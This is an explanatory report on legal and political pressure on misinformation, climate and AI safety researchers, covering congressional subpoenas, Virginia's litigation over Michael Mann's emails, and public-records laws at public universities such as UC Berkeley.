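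The Stanford Internet Observatory was a small university team that studied the abuse of social media. During the 2020 election it worked with researchers at the University of Washington and others to track false claims about voting, and they reported some posts to the platforms. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, suspected that federal officials had used researchers like these to censor conservatives. The researchers denied it.

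Stanford declined a voluntary request, so on 12 April 2023 the committee subpoenaed the Observatory's documents and gave it 16 days to respond. Stanford's lawyers produced some material, but on 1 June the committee wrote to them that this was "insufficient" (House Judiciary Committee, 2023). It publicised the complaint the same day in *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023). The committee later interviewed Alex Stamos, the Observatory's founding director, and in November published a report accusing the researchers of helping to censor Americans.

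Stanford gained time and avoided a contempt vote by producing only some of the documents, but this didn't satisfy the committee. Members of Congress can publish what they receive, and the Speech or Debate Clause generally protects them from lawsuits over it. A group that produces documents should assume that its critics may read them.

FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objected in its *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* that demanding information about academic research raises "serious red flags". *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a Washington Post report that the two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries Stanford faced had cost it millions of dollars in legal fees, and that online harassment had worn down students and scholars.

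In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person team was winding down. Stamos had left the previous November. Stanford had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the research director, and had told other staff to look for jobs.

Stanford denied that it had shut down or dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure, and said the founding grants were running out. It also said some of the work, including child safety research, would continue under new leadership. But its spokesperson, Dee Mostofi, said the university was still "deeply concerned" that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research, according to BTPM (2024), a public broadcaster.

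Both explanations could be partly true. Grants do run out, but a team that costs its university millions in legal fees will find it harder to win new ones. The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public also received demands from Jordan's committee, and its co-founder, Kate Starbird, gave an interview. That centre kept working, despite also facing many records requests. So congressional pressure doesn't always close a research group, and it is hard to say how much of the Observatory's decline it caused.

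Jordan's Republican colleagues on the committee called the news a "big win", The Washington Times reported. Jordan then wrote to the Observatory's lawyer that the Observatory still had to comply with the subpoena before it closed, according to National Review.

### Bargaining, publicity and delay

A congressional inquiry usually starts with a letter, which gives the recipient time to negotiate. ICNL recommends hiring a lawyer who knows congressional investigations and talking to the committee's minority staff, who may explain what the majority wants. A group could offer a briefing or a few finished documents instead of its emails. But a reasonable offer may not help much if the chairman mainly wants a public fight.

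Refusing outright can lead to a long dispute. In September 2025 the House Ways and Means Committee wrote to the People's Forum, a left-wing nonprofit funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. Its requests included the names of everyone who had given more than $5,000 since 2017. The committee sent more letters in 2026 and subpoenaed the People's Forum and two related groups on 21 July, according to ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*. In its cover letters, it rejected the argument that the First Amendment "categorically" protected them. The groups called the inquiry a witch hunt (Dorgan 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*). On 13 October the committee wrote to the groups again, apparently threatening to make their staff testify.

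A House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Singham-linked groups may therefore be able to delay until their subpoenas expire, but a committee can refer a group to the Justice Department or the tax authorities in the meantime. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body, so its subpoenas may survive into a new Congress.

### What Congress has asked about AI safety groups

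Congress sends nonprofits far more letters than subpoenas. By October 2026, ICNL had counted at least 85 congressional investigations of nonprofits since January 2025, and at least eight subpoenas. Its tracker for April 2025 to October 2026 lists no letter or subpoena to an AI safety group. ICNL selects what it tracks and relies on public sources, so it could have missed a private letter.

Members of Congress have mostly written to government agencies about AI safety groups. In December 2023 the House Science Committee's Republican and Democratic leaders wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up a government AI safety institute. They urged the agency to choose carefully which research it funded, according to Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

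In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland, asking the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people doing political work in the US for foreign interests to register and disclose their activities. Cruz couldn't issue a subpoena because Democrats controlled the Senate Commerce Committee, where he was the senior Republican. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists his evidence, which included the Centre's lobbying, its comments to federal agencies and a conference it co-hosted in San Francisco.

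Cruz also requested the department's communications with the Centre, according to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*. Coulter reported that the Centre told Reuters it knew of the request. The Centre had received no demand itself. A committee would have trouble enforcing a subpoena against a group in Britain, although it could subpoena the Centre's American partners and any staff in the US.

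In April 2025 Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, wrote directly to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on privacy and AI policy. In the letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he asked how the Forum had used federal grants and whether they had influenced its work on state AI laws. The Forum is not really an AI safety group, but it had joined the government's AI safety consortium, and Cruz put "safety" in scare quotes. This too was a voluntary request, but as chairman he might have been able to follow it with a subpoena.

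In 2026 Republicans in Congress turned their attention to foreign money in AI politics. Rep. Lance Gooden (2026) and five colleagues asked the Justice Department to examine whether groups campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. In September the House Science Committee asked four environmental and progressive groups about their foreign funders, citing fears of Chinese influence over AI and energy policy. One was 350.org, which Smith had subpoenaed in 2016. Both inquiries mostly concerned opposition to data centres, and Gooden named no AI safety group. But an AI safety group that lobbied on chip exports with money from a European foundation could get the same questions.

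The political climate was also worsening for these groups. Senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism that month, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). If committee members made similar remarks, a court following *Eastland* would ignore them.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take over the committees in January. Republicans, including Cruz, will lose their chairmanships and their subpoena power. They can still request information by letter, as Democrats have had to do. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures. Both companies sent some information but less than he wanted, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major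 Security Lapses* (2026).

A change in party control has helped nonprofits before. In 2018 the House Natural Resources Committee was investigating whether four environmental groups were foreign agents, and the inquiry ended when Democrats took over the committee in 2019.

Democrats may also investigate AI safety groups. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, signed the 2023 letter about AI safety research and opposed SB 1047. She has already told agencies, companies and individuals to preserve their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding expects Democratic committees to turn to private organisations when the administration refuses to answer them.

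The Justice Department will still answer to President Trump, so it may not prosecute someone who defies a Democratic committee. The committee could sue instead, but a lawsuit would be slow.

A friendly committee could cause trouble for an evaluator too. In October 2026 METR published a redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who runs the company's UK business, refused on 4 December because the missing parts were commercially sensitive. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day asking for a confidential copy.

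A congressional committee that got the same refusal could subpoena METR. METR's confidentiality promise to Anthropic would not by itself excuse it from complying. The promise might persuade the committee to read the report in private, as Byrne offered to do, but a court could not enforce that arrangement against the members.

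## How did the University of Virginia keep Michael Mann's emails private?

The University of Virginia (UVA) kept climate scientist Michael Mann's emails private by winning two cases in the Supreme Court of Virginia, in 2012 and 2014. Mann had left UVA in 2005, but the university still had his files. In 2010, a judge stopped Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, from getting the emails. A few months later, an advocacy group filed a records request for much the same emails, and it lost too. The Supreme Court of Virginia decided the first case on the meaning of "person" in a fraud statute and the second mainly on the meaning of "proprietary" in an open-records law, though most of the public argument was about academic freedom, the principle that scholars should be able to do research without political interference.

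### The hockey stick

Mann taught environmental sciences at UVA from 1999 to 2005 and then moved to Pennsylvania State University. In 1998 and 1999 he published two reconstructions of past temperatures with Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes. Thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so the three estimated earlier temperatures from indirect evidence such as tree rings and ice cores. The second paper's graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years became known as the "hockey stick" because its long, slightly falling line ended in a steep twentieth-century rise.

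The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, featured the graph prominently in its 2001 report. This made it famous, and opponents of climate policy spent years attacking its statistics. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council broadly supported Mann's main finding but was less confident about the centuries before 1600.

Mann's critics accused him again in late 2009, after someone stole emails from a British climate research unit whose scientists had corresponded with him. Cuccinelli, a Republican who believed scientists had skewed the evidence for global warming, became attorney general in January 2010. In February he sued to overturn the federal government's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

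### What Cuccinelli demanded

On 23 April 2010 Cuccinelli's office issued two identical civil investigative demands, one to the university and one to its governing board, the Rector and Visitors. His deputy later said the second was just a precaution. The demands relied on the Virginia Fraud Against Taxpayers Act, which lets the state recover three times its losses, plus a penalty, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money.

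The demands named five research grants that Mann had listed on his CV. Federal agencies had funded four of them and UVA the fifth. Together they were worth about $466,000, according to the University of Virginia (2010). Helderman (2010), a Washington Post reporter, wrote that UVA had until 27 May to produce the materials Mann had submitted with his applications and all his correspondence with 39 other scientists since 1999. Cuccinelli also wanted Mann's messages with research assistants and secretaries, any computer code he had written that UVA still had, and an explanation of who had destroyed any documents that no longer existed.

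Cuccinelli argued that the stolen emails suggested some climate data "may have been deliberately manipulated", and that using manipulated data to apply for state grants could be fraud. The full statement, which Graham reproduces in *Cuccinelli*, also denied that the office was investigating Mann's scientific conclusions. The office would probably have had to investigate them, because it could not show that Mann had lied about the data without first showing that the data were false.

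### UVA decides to fight

UVA at first said it had no choice but to comply, according to SEJ's *University May Fight Cuccinelli Demand*. The Hook's *Oh, Mann* reports that UVA's spokesperson told a local weekly the university would fulfil its legal obligation. The ACLU of Virginia and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) then wrote to UVA, urging it to go to court. The Faculty Senate also objected to the demands, and more than 800 academics at Virginia's public colleges and universities signed a petition against them.

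Some of the objections came from the other side of the climate debate. Chip Knappenberger worked with Patrick Michaels, a former UVA climatologist known for doubting the seriousness of global warming. Knappenberger told The Hook's readers that he hadn't liked it when politicians went after Michaels and didn't like it when they went after Mann. He worried that politicians would end up deciding which science was acceptable at Virginia's public universities.

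UVA then had to ask Cuccinelli for permission to hire a law firm to oppose him, because the attorney general has to approve any outside lawyers the university hires, according to The Cavalier Daily (2025), UVA's student newspaper. He agreed, and at UVA's request he also extended the deadline to 26 July and reduced the set of documents he was demanding. On 14 May the university announced that it had hired Hogan Lovells, a large law firm, and on 27 May it asked the circuit court in Albemarle County, where the university is, to set the demands aside.

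### The August 2010 ruling

Judge Paul Peatross set both demands aside on 30 August. He ruled, contrary to UVA's argument, that the Act let the attorney general send demands to a state university, but he found that these demands did not meet its requirements.

The Act allows a demand when the attorney general has "reason to believe" that the recipient may hold relevant material. Cuccinelli's office thought he could decide this for himself. Peatross held that the reason had to be objective so that a court could check it, because otherwise the attorney general would have "unbridled discretion" to say that he believed something. FIRE's *Judge Sets Aside Virginia Attorney General’s University of Virginia Document Demands* (2010) quotes this part of the ruling at length. A demand must also state the nature of the suspected conduct. Cuccinelli's deputy pointed the judge to 15 pages of explanation.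 Peatross wrote that he had read them carefully and understood the controversy over Mann's work, but that it was still "not clear what [Mann] did that was misleading, false or fraudulent" in getting money from Virginia.

The judge also ruled that any future demand could cover only attempts to get state money after 1 January 2003, when the Act took effect. The UVA grant dated from 2001, so the attorney general would have to show that UVA had paid some of it out after that date. Even then, he could ask only for correspondence about the grant application and the payments.

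Peatross seems to have thought that the attorney general could not investigate the four federal grants either. The University of Virginia (2010) announced this as a firm holding, but Peatross had said only that the attorney general should not be able to investigate those grants if both sides agreed that they were federal.

Four civil liberties and academic groups had submitted a brief arguing that the investigation would harm academic freedom. UVA reported that Peatross thought academic freedom should be considered in deciding whether an inquiry into professors was proper. But he also wrote that the attorney general "has the right to investigate" if he meets the statute's other requirements, and The Hook's *Peatross decides* (2010) said Peatross seemed reluctant to create a privilege for academics. Cuccinelli said he was pleased that the judge had agreed with him on several points. Mann called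 the ruling a victory for all scientists who feared a "politically motivated witch hunt".

### The second demand

Peatross had left Cuccinelli free to issue a new demand, and he did so on 29 September. It concerned only the $214,700 grant that UVA had funded, which Mann shared with two other researchers, and this time it described the suspected fraud. Mann's grant application had referred to his earlier work, including two papers whose conclusions, Cuccinelli said, showed "a complete lack of rigor" in their statistics. If Mann knew or should have known that the papers could mislead UVA when it awarded the money, he might be liable.

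Mann replied that the grant had paid for research on how vegetation and the atmosphere interact in the African savannah, which had nothing to do with the hockey stick. FIRE's *Virginia attorney general issues new demand for University of Virginia documents* accepted that academic freedom would probably not protect someone who deliberately misled a funder, but doubted that a lack of rigour could amount to fraud. If it could, the article said, many professors' grant applications could be called fraudulent.

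The demand was now about one grant, but it still covered eight years of documents from 14 parts of the university and Mann's communications with 39 people, as many as before. UVA asked the court to set the demand aside and to pause the dispute while Cuccinelli appealed the August ruling (University of Virginia, 2010).

### Why UVA was not a "person"

The Supreme Court of Virginia decided the appeal on 2 March 2012, in *Cuccinelli v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia*. The Act lets the attorney general send a demand to "any person", which it defines to cover individuals and a list of bodies that includes corporations, firms, associations, partnerships, businesses and trusts. Cuccinelli argued that UVA's governing board was a person because it is a corporation under state law. Peatross had agreed.

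Justice LeRoy Millette, writing for the majority, gave three main reasons for reading the list differently.

The first was an old rule that a general statute does not bind the state unless it names the state or clearly must include it. The Act's definition of "person" does not mention state agencies, and the court had long treated UVA as one. Earlier attorneys general had also treated state universities as state agencies in their official opinions. Millette added that Virginia's legislature knew how to include public bodies, since other state laws define "person" to cover them.

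He also thought that Cuccinelli's reading would make the rest of the Act incoherent. The Act defines "Commonwealth" to include state agencies. It makes a "person" who cheats liable to the Commonwealth, and it lets a private "person" sue on the Commonwealth's behalf. If UVA were both a "person" and part of the Commonwealth, it would be liable to itself. And since only some state agencies are corporations, the attorney general could send demands to some agencies but not others, for no obvious reason.

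The third reason was that words in a list usually have related meanings. "Corporation" is listed with firms, partnerships and businesses, so Millette took it to mean a private corporation.

Peatross had set the demands aside without prejudice, which allowed Cuccinelli to correct them, but the Supreme Court set them aside with prejudice, so he could not reissue them. The majority didn't consider whether he had a good reason to suspect Mann or had described the fraud properly, because the university was not subject to such demands. Millette's opinion does not rely on academic freedom or the First Amendment. A private university, an AI safety nonprofit or an individual professor could not use the argument that won, because each is a "person" under the Act.

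Justice Elizabeth McClanahan agreed with the result but dissented from the majority's main holding. One section of the Act bars lawsuits against state agencies when the suits rely on information the state already had. She reasoned that this made sense only if people could sue agencies in other circumstances, so agencies had to be "persons". She added that the attorney general must investigate violations before suing and would need documents from the agency involved. She would still have set these demands aside because they didn't say what Mann was supposed to have done. But she disagreed with Peatross that a demand has to state the attorney general's "reason to believe", and she would have let Cuccinelli seek Mann's emails again with a better demand.

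### The records request

By then a second attempt to get the emails was under way. On 6 January 2011 the American Tradition Institute (ATI), a group that sought climate scientists' emails in several states, sent UVA a request under Virginia's Freedom of Information Act. Robert Marshall, a Republican state legislator, joined the request, which covered every document Mann had produced or received while working for the university. Unlike Cuccinelli, they did not have to allege that Mann had done anything wrong.

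According to the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Court recognizes proprietary value of university research communications* (2014), UVA found 34,062 documents on a server that might be relevant and narrowed them to about 8,000. It estimated the work would cost $8,500 and asked for $2,000 in advance. By early April its staff had reviewed about 1,000 documents and used up the deposit, so ATI paid more. When UVA missed a date for releasing the first batch, ATI sued.

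In May 2011 the trial court ordered UVA to release 1,793 emails within 90 days. UVA could withhold documents it believed in good faith to be exempt, but it had to give copies of them to ATI's lawyers so that they could challenge its choices. The lawyers could use these copies only for the lawsuit and could not show them to anyone else. Mann asked to join the case that September, arguing that UVA could not adequately protect his privacy, academic freedom and free speech. The court let him join on 1 November.

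A judge would have needed a very long time to read thousands of emails, so UVA chose 14 examples and ATI chose 17, which he read in private. He decided that Mann's purely personal messages were not public records, and that his professional messages were public records but exempt from disclosure. According to a Washington Post report quoted in IRE's *Virginia Supreme Court*, UVA turned over about 1,000 documents and withheld another 12,000. These numbers don't match the court's, perhaps because the Post was counting something different.

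### What "proprietary" meant

Virginia law has an exemption for university research, and UVA had to prove seven things to use it:

1. The request was for data, records or information.
2. The material was of a proprietary nature.
3. Faculty or staff at a public university had produced or collected it, or someone else had done so for them.
4. It came from study or research on a medical, scientific, technical or scholarly issue.
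5. The university had sponsored the research, alone or with a government body or private organisation.
6. It was not one of the university's financial or administrative records.
7. No one had publicly released, published, copyrighted or patented it.

The main dispute was about the second requirement, because the statute doesn't define "proprietary". ATI said information was proprietary only if releasing it would cost the university money. It argued that owning the secret recipe for Coke was different from profiting from it. UVA preferred a definition from a 1980 case, in which the court described a proprietary right as one that normally goes with "ownership, title, and possession".

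On 17 April 2014 the Supreme Court of Virginia chose UVA's definition. Justice Donald Lemons wrote that the legislature had meant to keep public universities from being at a disadvantage to private ones, and that the disadvantage could be more than financial. He included harm to research, difficulty in hiring and keeping professors, weaker expectations of confidentiality, and "impairment of free thought and expression".

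Lemons relied on a sworn statement by John Simon, UVA's provost, who had previously worked at Duke, a private university that open-records laws do not cover. Simon said that scientists at places like Duke would stop collaborating with colleagues at UVA if every email about drafts or early results could become public. He also said UVA would struggle to recruit professors and would lose some to private universities. These were predictions, with no count of professors who had left, and Simon had an interest in the outcome. But ATI's main argument was about the meaning of a word, and the court was willing to defer to the trial judge on the evidence.

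ATI also argued that UVA had given up the exemption when, while preparing for trial, it gave the emails to Mann, who no longer worked there. The court did not accept that this made the emails public.

The ruling protected academic work much more directly than the one in 2012, but it interpreted only one state's statute. AAUP's *American Tradition Institute v. Rector & Visitors of the University of Virginia* acknowledges this while calling the reasoning a strong rationale for defending academic freedom elsewhere. Even in Virginia, the exemption would not obviously cover a professor's emails about a bill, because of the fourth requirement. It also lets the university release exempt records if it wants to, so Mann depended on his former employer's willingness to keep fighting, and the university had initially planned to comply with Cuccinelli.

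### The press's objection

The AAUP, the National Academy of Sciences and several associations of universities submitted briefs supporting UVA. News organisations supported ATI. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued in *The American Tradition Institute v. University of Virginia* that the lower court's definition was so broad that it would exempt any document a government agency possessed. It submitted its brief with 17 media organisations, most of which were probably less concerned with Mann's emails than with later cases that might involve a police department or a state contract.

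The committee was right about the definition. Anything on UVA's server is in UVA's possession, so the second requirement excludes almost nothing. The research exemption's other six requirements still limit what a university can withhold. But Justice William Mims noted in a separate opinion that "proprietary" appears in 19 other provisions of Virginia's open-records law. He agreed with the result but feared the court would have to apply the same definition to those provisions, and he urged the legislature to define the word.

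The ruling also helped people whose politics were quite different from those of Mann's critics and supporters. Within two months, UVA faced another high-profile records request, this time from gay rights activists on the left (Halpern 2014, *More High Profile FOIA Requests at the University of Virginia*). Michael Halpern of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the university now had a precedent for dealing with it.

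### Who paid

By the autumn of 2010, when the appeal had barely begun, UVA had spent $350,000 in private funds on legal fees to resist Cuccinelli's demands. Virginia's taxpayers paid for Cuccinelli's side. When Cuccinelli lost, Mann said it was sad that the money had gone to a "witch hunt" instead of something like protecting the state's coast from rising seas.

The records case was probably cheaper for UVA, whose own lawyers argued it on appeal. The Supreme Court also held that Virginia law lets a public body charge for checking whether documents are exempt, as well as for finding and copying them, so ATI had to pay UVA to work out which emails the university could withhold. Such charges might deter some requesters, although $8,500 is not much for an organisation prepared to litigate for three years.

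### Whether UVA should have resisted

Cuccinelli's office thought the 2012 ruling had let a state agency hide the state's own property from state investigators. The objection has some merit, because UVA is a public body, Mann was a public employee, and one of the grants came from the university's own money. Most people would be alarmed if a state roads department refused to give the attorney general its emails about a suspicious contract, and the ruling would block this kind of demand there too. An agency that has been cheated normally wants to help investigators, but it might not if the suspect is a respected colleague or an investigation would embarrass it.

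Academics sometimes commit fraud, and nobody in the case established that they should be immune from investigation. Peatross and McClanahan both thought the attorney general could investigate grants at a state university. Cuccinelli also agreed early on to a longer deadline and fewer documents, so UVA might have been able to settle the matter for much less than $350,000. If he had had evidence of fraud, he could have sued Mann and sought the emails in the lawsuit.

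Cuccinelli never sued, which is one of the better arguments for UVA's decision to fight his demands. Penn State investigated the accusations against Mann and cleared him in the summer of 2010. After two attempts and many pages of explanation, Cuccinelli's best theory was that Mann had cited his own disputed papers in an application for a different project. A judge had told him to keep to the application and payments for one grant, but his second demand still covered 39 people, so UVA probably could not have negotiated him down to a reasonable request.

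UVA would have had a much weaker case for refusing if Attorney General Ken Cuccinelli had asked only for the $214,700 grant's application and payment records. Those would have been enough to start looking for fraud, and they would have revealed little about Mann's private discussions with other scientists.

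## Can open-records laws reach AI researchers at public universities?

Open-records laws cover AI safety researchers at public universities such as UC Berkeley, but mostly not those at private ones such as Stanford. The University of Virginia won its second fight over climate scientist Michael Mann's emails because Virginia exempts university research. California has no such exemption, so Berkeley's lawyers would have to persuade a judge, case by case, that secrecy served the public better than disclosure. Nobody has publicly reported a records request for the files of an AI safety researcher at a public university. Climate researchers have received more than a hundred requests in five years, and their experience is a fair guide to what an AI researcher could keep private.

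### Whose files the laws cover

UC Berkeley has at least two well-known AI safety teams. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016, studies how to build AI systems that reliably serve people's preferences. The AI Security Initiative, part of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, works on how companies and governments should manage AI risks. Because Berkeley is a public university, California's Public Records Act applies to both teams as it does to any other department.

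Many other American academics in the field work at private universities, including Stanford, MIT, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. State records laws generally don't apply there.

Jonathan Adler, a law professor, writes in Reason's *On FOI Requests and Other Benefits of Working at a Public University* (2026) that he never had to think about records requests in 25 years at Case Western Reserve, a private university in Ohio. He then received two within about a year of moving to William & Mary, a public university in Virginia. Both asked for his messages with people involved in climate lawsuits, presumably because he had criticised attempts to block those lawsuits. Neither could cover messages from before his move. If an AI researcher moved from Berkeley, which is public, to Stanford, which is private, their old emails could still be requested, since Berkeley could still hold them, as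 UVA held Mann's.

Open-records laws can reach messages that researchers at private universities send to colleagues at public ones. If a Stanford researcher writes a paper with someone at Berkeley, Berkeley probably has most of their correspondence.

### Requests about AI so far

The closest documented case concerns AI policy, not safety. In 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers used California's public records act to request the emails that Michael Norman, an astrophysicist at UC San Diego, had exchanged since January with members of a federal AI task force, which was planning how to give academics access to computing power and data. *NAIRRTF emails* (Feathers, 2021) listed the members, including the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Oren Etzioni.

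People interested in AI safety itself have mostly sent their records requests to the federal government. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute, set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to advise it. That April, Feathers requested the agendas and minutes of all the consortium's meetings (*AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, 2024). NIST sent some documents, and the request is now marked as completed.

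Other requesters had political complaints. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, wanted to know why President Biden had used emergency powers to regulate AI. It sued in January 2024 because NIST and the Commerce Department had not answered its request after more than two months, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, sent NIST a much broader request. It was investigating whether the agency had unlawfully suppressed speech in AI development, according to the group's *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers* (2025).

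Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) requested every message between the institute's staff and any consortium member that contained terms such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias", or that used "bias" in the same paragraph as "AI" or "model". Machine-learning researchers regularly use those words together, often in a purely statistical sense, so the request would probably have included a lot of ordinary technical discussion. It would also have included emails from university researchers and nonprofits in the consortium, without anyone asking them directly.

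Reporters asked the California legislature for records that might show who had influenced SB 53, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. They had already asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to explain its late amendments. He said he couldn't recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the organisations involved.

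University AI safety researchers may well be the next to face records requests. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published by the Foundation for Freedom Online in September 2026, compares AI safety experts to the "censorship industry", the group's term for the misinformation researchers whom Jordan's committee investigated. It singles out METR and an AI safety researcher who previously worked on disinformation. The article contains no records request, but misinformation researchers faced similar accusations before and during the wave of requests for their emails.

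Some records requests targeting AI researchers may already exist without anyone having noticed. For *Inside the anti-climate campaign against researchers*, Harvey, Clark and Hiar (2026) had to search universities' online portals or request their logs to count the requests aimed at climate researchers. They found more than 100, filed at 19 public universities and targeting at least 30 people over five years. More than half came after Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024. Two conservative nonprofits, the Patriots Foundation and Government Accountability & Oversight, filed most of them. Nobody has published a similar count for AI researchers.

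Records requests to climate researchers increased as courts moved towards using their research. About two dozen lawsuits against fossil fuel companies are under way in the US, and many of the targeted academics study how much global warming has worsened particular disasters. Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026) report in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* that allies of the fossil fuel industry have been attacking this kind of research. AI safety research could become just as useful in court. Eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, and if one of them relied on a Berkeley study, people who wanted OpenAI to win would have a reason to request the researchers' emails about it.

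### University business and private accounts

An open-records law covers a professor's message only if it counts as a public record, which usually depends on whether it concerns the university's business. This can be hard to determine because a professor's field often overlaps with her political and charitable work.

A lawsuit over the emails of Rachel Rothschild, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave Michigan's courts a good test case. Rothschild helped design "climate superfund" laws, which require oil companies to pay towards the costs of climate change. Three groups have filed seven records requests about her since February 2024, according to Harvey and colleagues. One of them, Government Accountability & Oversight, sued the university that summer after it refused to release her emails about the laws. The group also tried to question Rothschild under oath, according to the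 Society of Environmental Journalists' *Group Targets Law Prof Who Inspired Laws to Hold Fossil Industry Accountable* (2025).

A group requested messages from climate professor Rachel Rothschild's personal accounts, including correspondence with people she had represented for free before she joined the university, according to *Climate Professor Rachel Rothschild Prevails Against Dark Money Attack* by the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which was part of her defence team. Michigan's open-records law covers documents that a public body prepares, owns, uses or keeps "in the performance of an official function". In August 2026 Judge Michael Gadola dismissed the case in a 24-page decision, holding that the emails did not relate to Rothschild's official duties, according to a New York Times report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Michigan Prevails in Email Access Dispute* (2026). He found "no factual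 support" for the group's claims, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *August update* (2026).

This is about as close as any case has come to an AI professor's private emails about an AI bill. But it was a trial-level decision, so other Michigan judges don't have to follow it, and it didn't protect professors' work emails. *Freedom of Information Act Guidance for Faculty* (2026), by the Protections for Faculty Working Group, reports that the university tells faculty their emails, texts, calendars and draft papers can all be public records. The university does not treat lecture notes that way. The working group found this hard to explain, since teaching is surely more of an official function than texting on a personal phone.

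Advice that researchers send to politicians is also much easier to obtain if it was sent from a work account. In May 2020 the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, wanted to know who had advised Michigan's governor on Covid restrictions. Michigan's records law exempts the governor's office, so the centre asked the University of Michigan for three employees' emails to state officials. The university blacked out much of what it released, citing an exemption for frank communications, and a court rejected its use of the exemption, according to the Mackinac Center's *Court says U-M must release documents advising Whitmer about 2020 COVID orders*. Someone who wanted to know who had advised California's legislators on an AI bill could likewise request emails from a public university instead of the legislature.

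California protects private accounts less than Michigan did for Rothschild. *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017) concerned officials who had discussed city business on their own phones and email accounts. The state's Supreme Court rejected the city's argument that the law could not reach an employee's personal account, and held that messages about public business are public records wherever the employee keeps them. Courts decide whether a message qualifies by looking at its content, purpose and audience, and at whether the employee wrote it as part of her job. Instead of searching the phone itself, the agency can ask the employee to search it and state under oath what she withheld.

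### Drafts, peer review and the balancing test

Once a message counts as a public record, the university needs an exemption to withhold it. In California that usually means the "clearly outweighs" test. Both the word "clearly" and the state's constitution favour the requester. The California Court of Appeal explained in a 2013 case that, under the constitution, judges must read a law broadly if it furthers public access and narrowly if it limits access.

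The University of California won the leading case on research records. In 2008, shortly before Californians voted on a measure restricting cages for farm animals, UC Davis published a study of what the restrictions would cost egg producers. The Humane Society, which supported the measure, asked for the records behind the study. In *Humane Society of U.S. v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Court of Appeal let the university withhold the researchers' communications from before publication. The university's lawyers called this a "significant victory" because it protected unpublished data and records about the study's funding, preparation and publication. But the ruling covered one set of documents, and the university had to persuade the court that disclosure would harm research.

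The ruling did not help Constance Iloh, a UC Irvine professor, in a records dispute ten years later. Journals had withdrawn or corrected some of her articles amid concerns about plagiarism and inaccurate citations. The organisation behind Retraction Watch, a news site that covers such cases, asked the university for correspondence about them. The university planned to release it, and Iloh sued. In January 2023 an appeals court refused to block the release while her case continued. It distinguished *Humane Society* because her messages dated from after publication, when the need for researchers to speak freely about unfinished work was much weaker.

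The news organisation then tried to have Iloh's suit thrown out under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets people quickly end lawsuits that target their speech and recover their legal fees. That attempt also failed. Severson & Werson's *Iloh v. Regents of University of California (2023) 94 Cal.App.5th 947* recounts that her suit was meant to stop the university from producing the documents, and that the court held it arose from the university's decision to release them, not from the journalists' request. Under the two rulings, California professors can sue to keep their records private if the university won't defend them, but they need a good exemption to succeed.

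AI researchers often post papers online before any journal has reviewed them, so it can be hard to say when a paper counts as published. Emails about a draft would probably count as prepublication. Emails answering a company's complaint about a paper that had been online for six months look more like Iloh's, even if the authors were still revising it for a conference. Peer reviewers' comments should usually be safer from disclosure, since they come before formal publication and reviewers expect confidentiality.

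Other states protect drafts more explicitly. A separate Michigan law can exempt an unpublished draft until the author has had an opportunity to publish it. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund grades every state's protection of research records from A to F. States whose laws exclude researchers' records entirely get the best grades, according to FIRE's *New report sheds light on how open records laws impact academic freedom*.

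A public university can't exempt a record from disclosure just by promising to keep it secret. An AI company might let a Berkeley team test an unreleased model on condition that the results stay private, but to withhold them, the university would have to show that they contained trade secrets or that releasing them would do more harm than good. The company would no doubt help argue this, so its technical secrets would probably be safer than the researchers' emails about them.

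### Arizona, Washington and the United Kingdom

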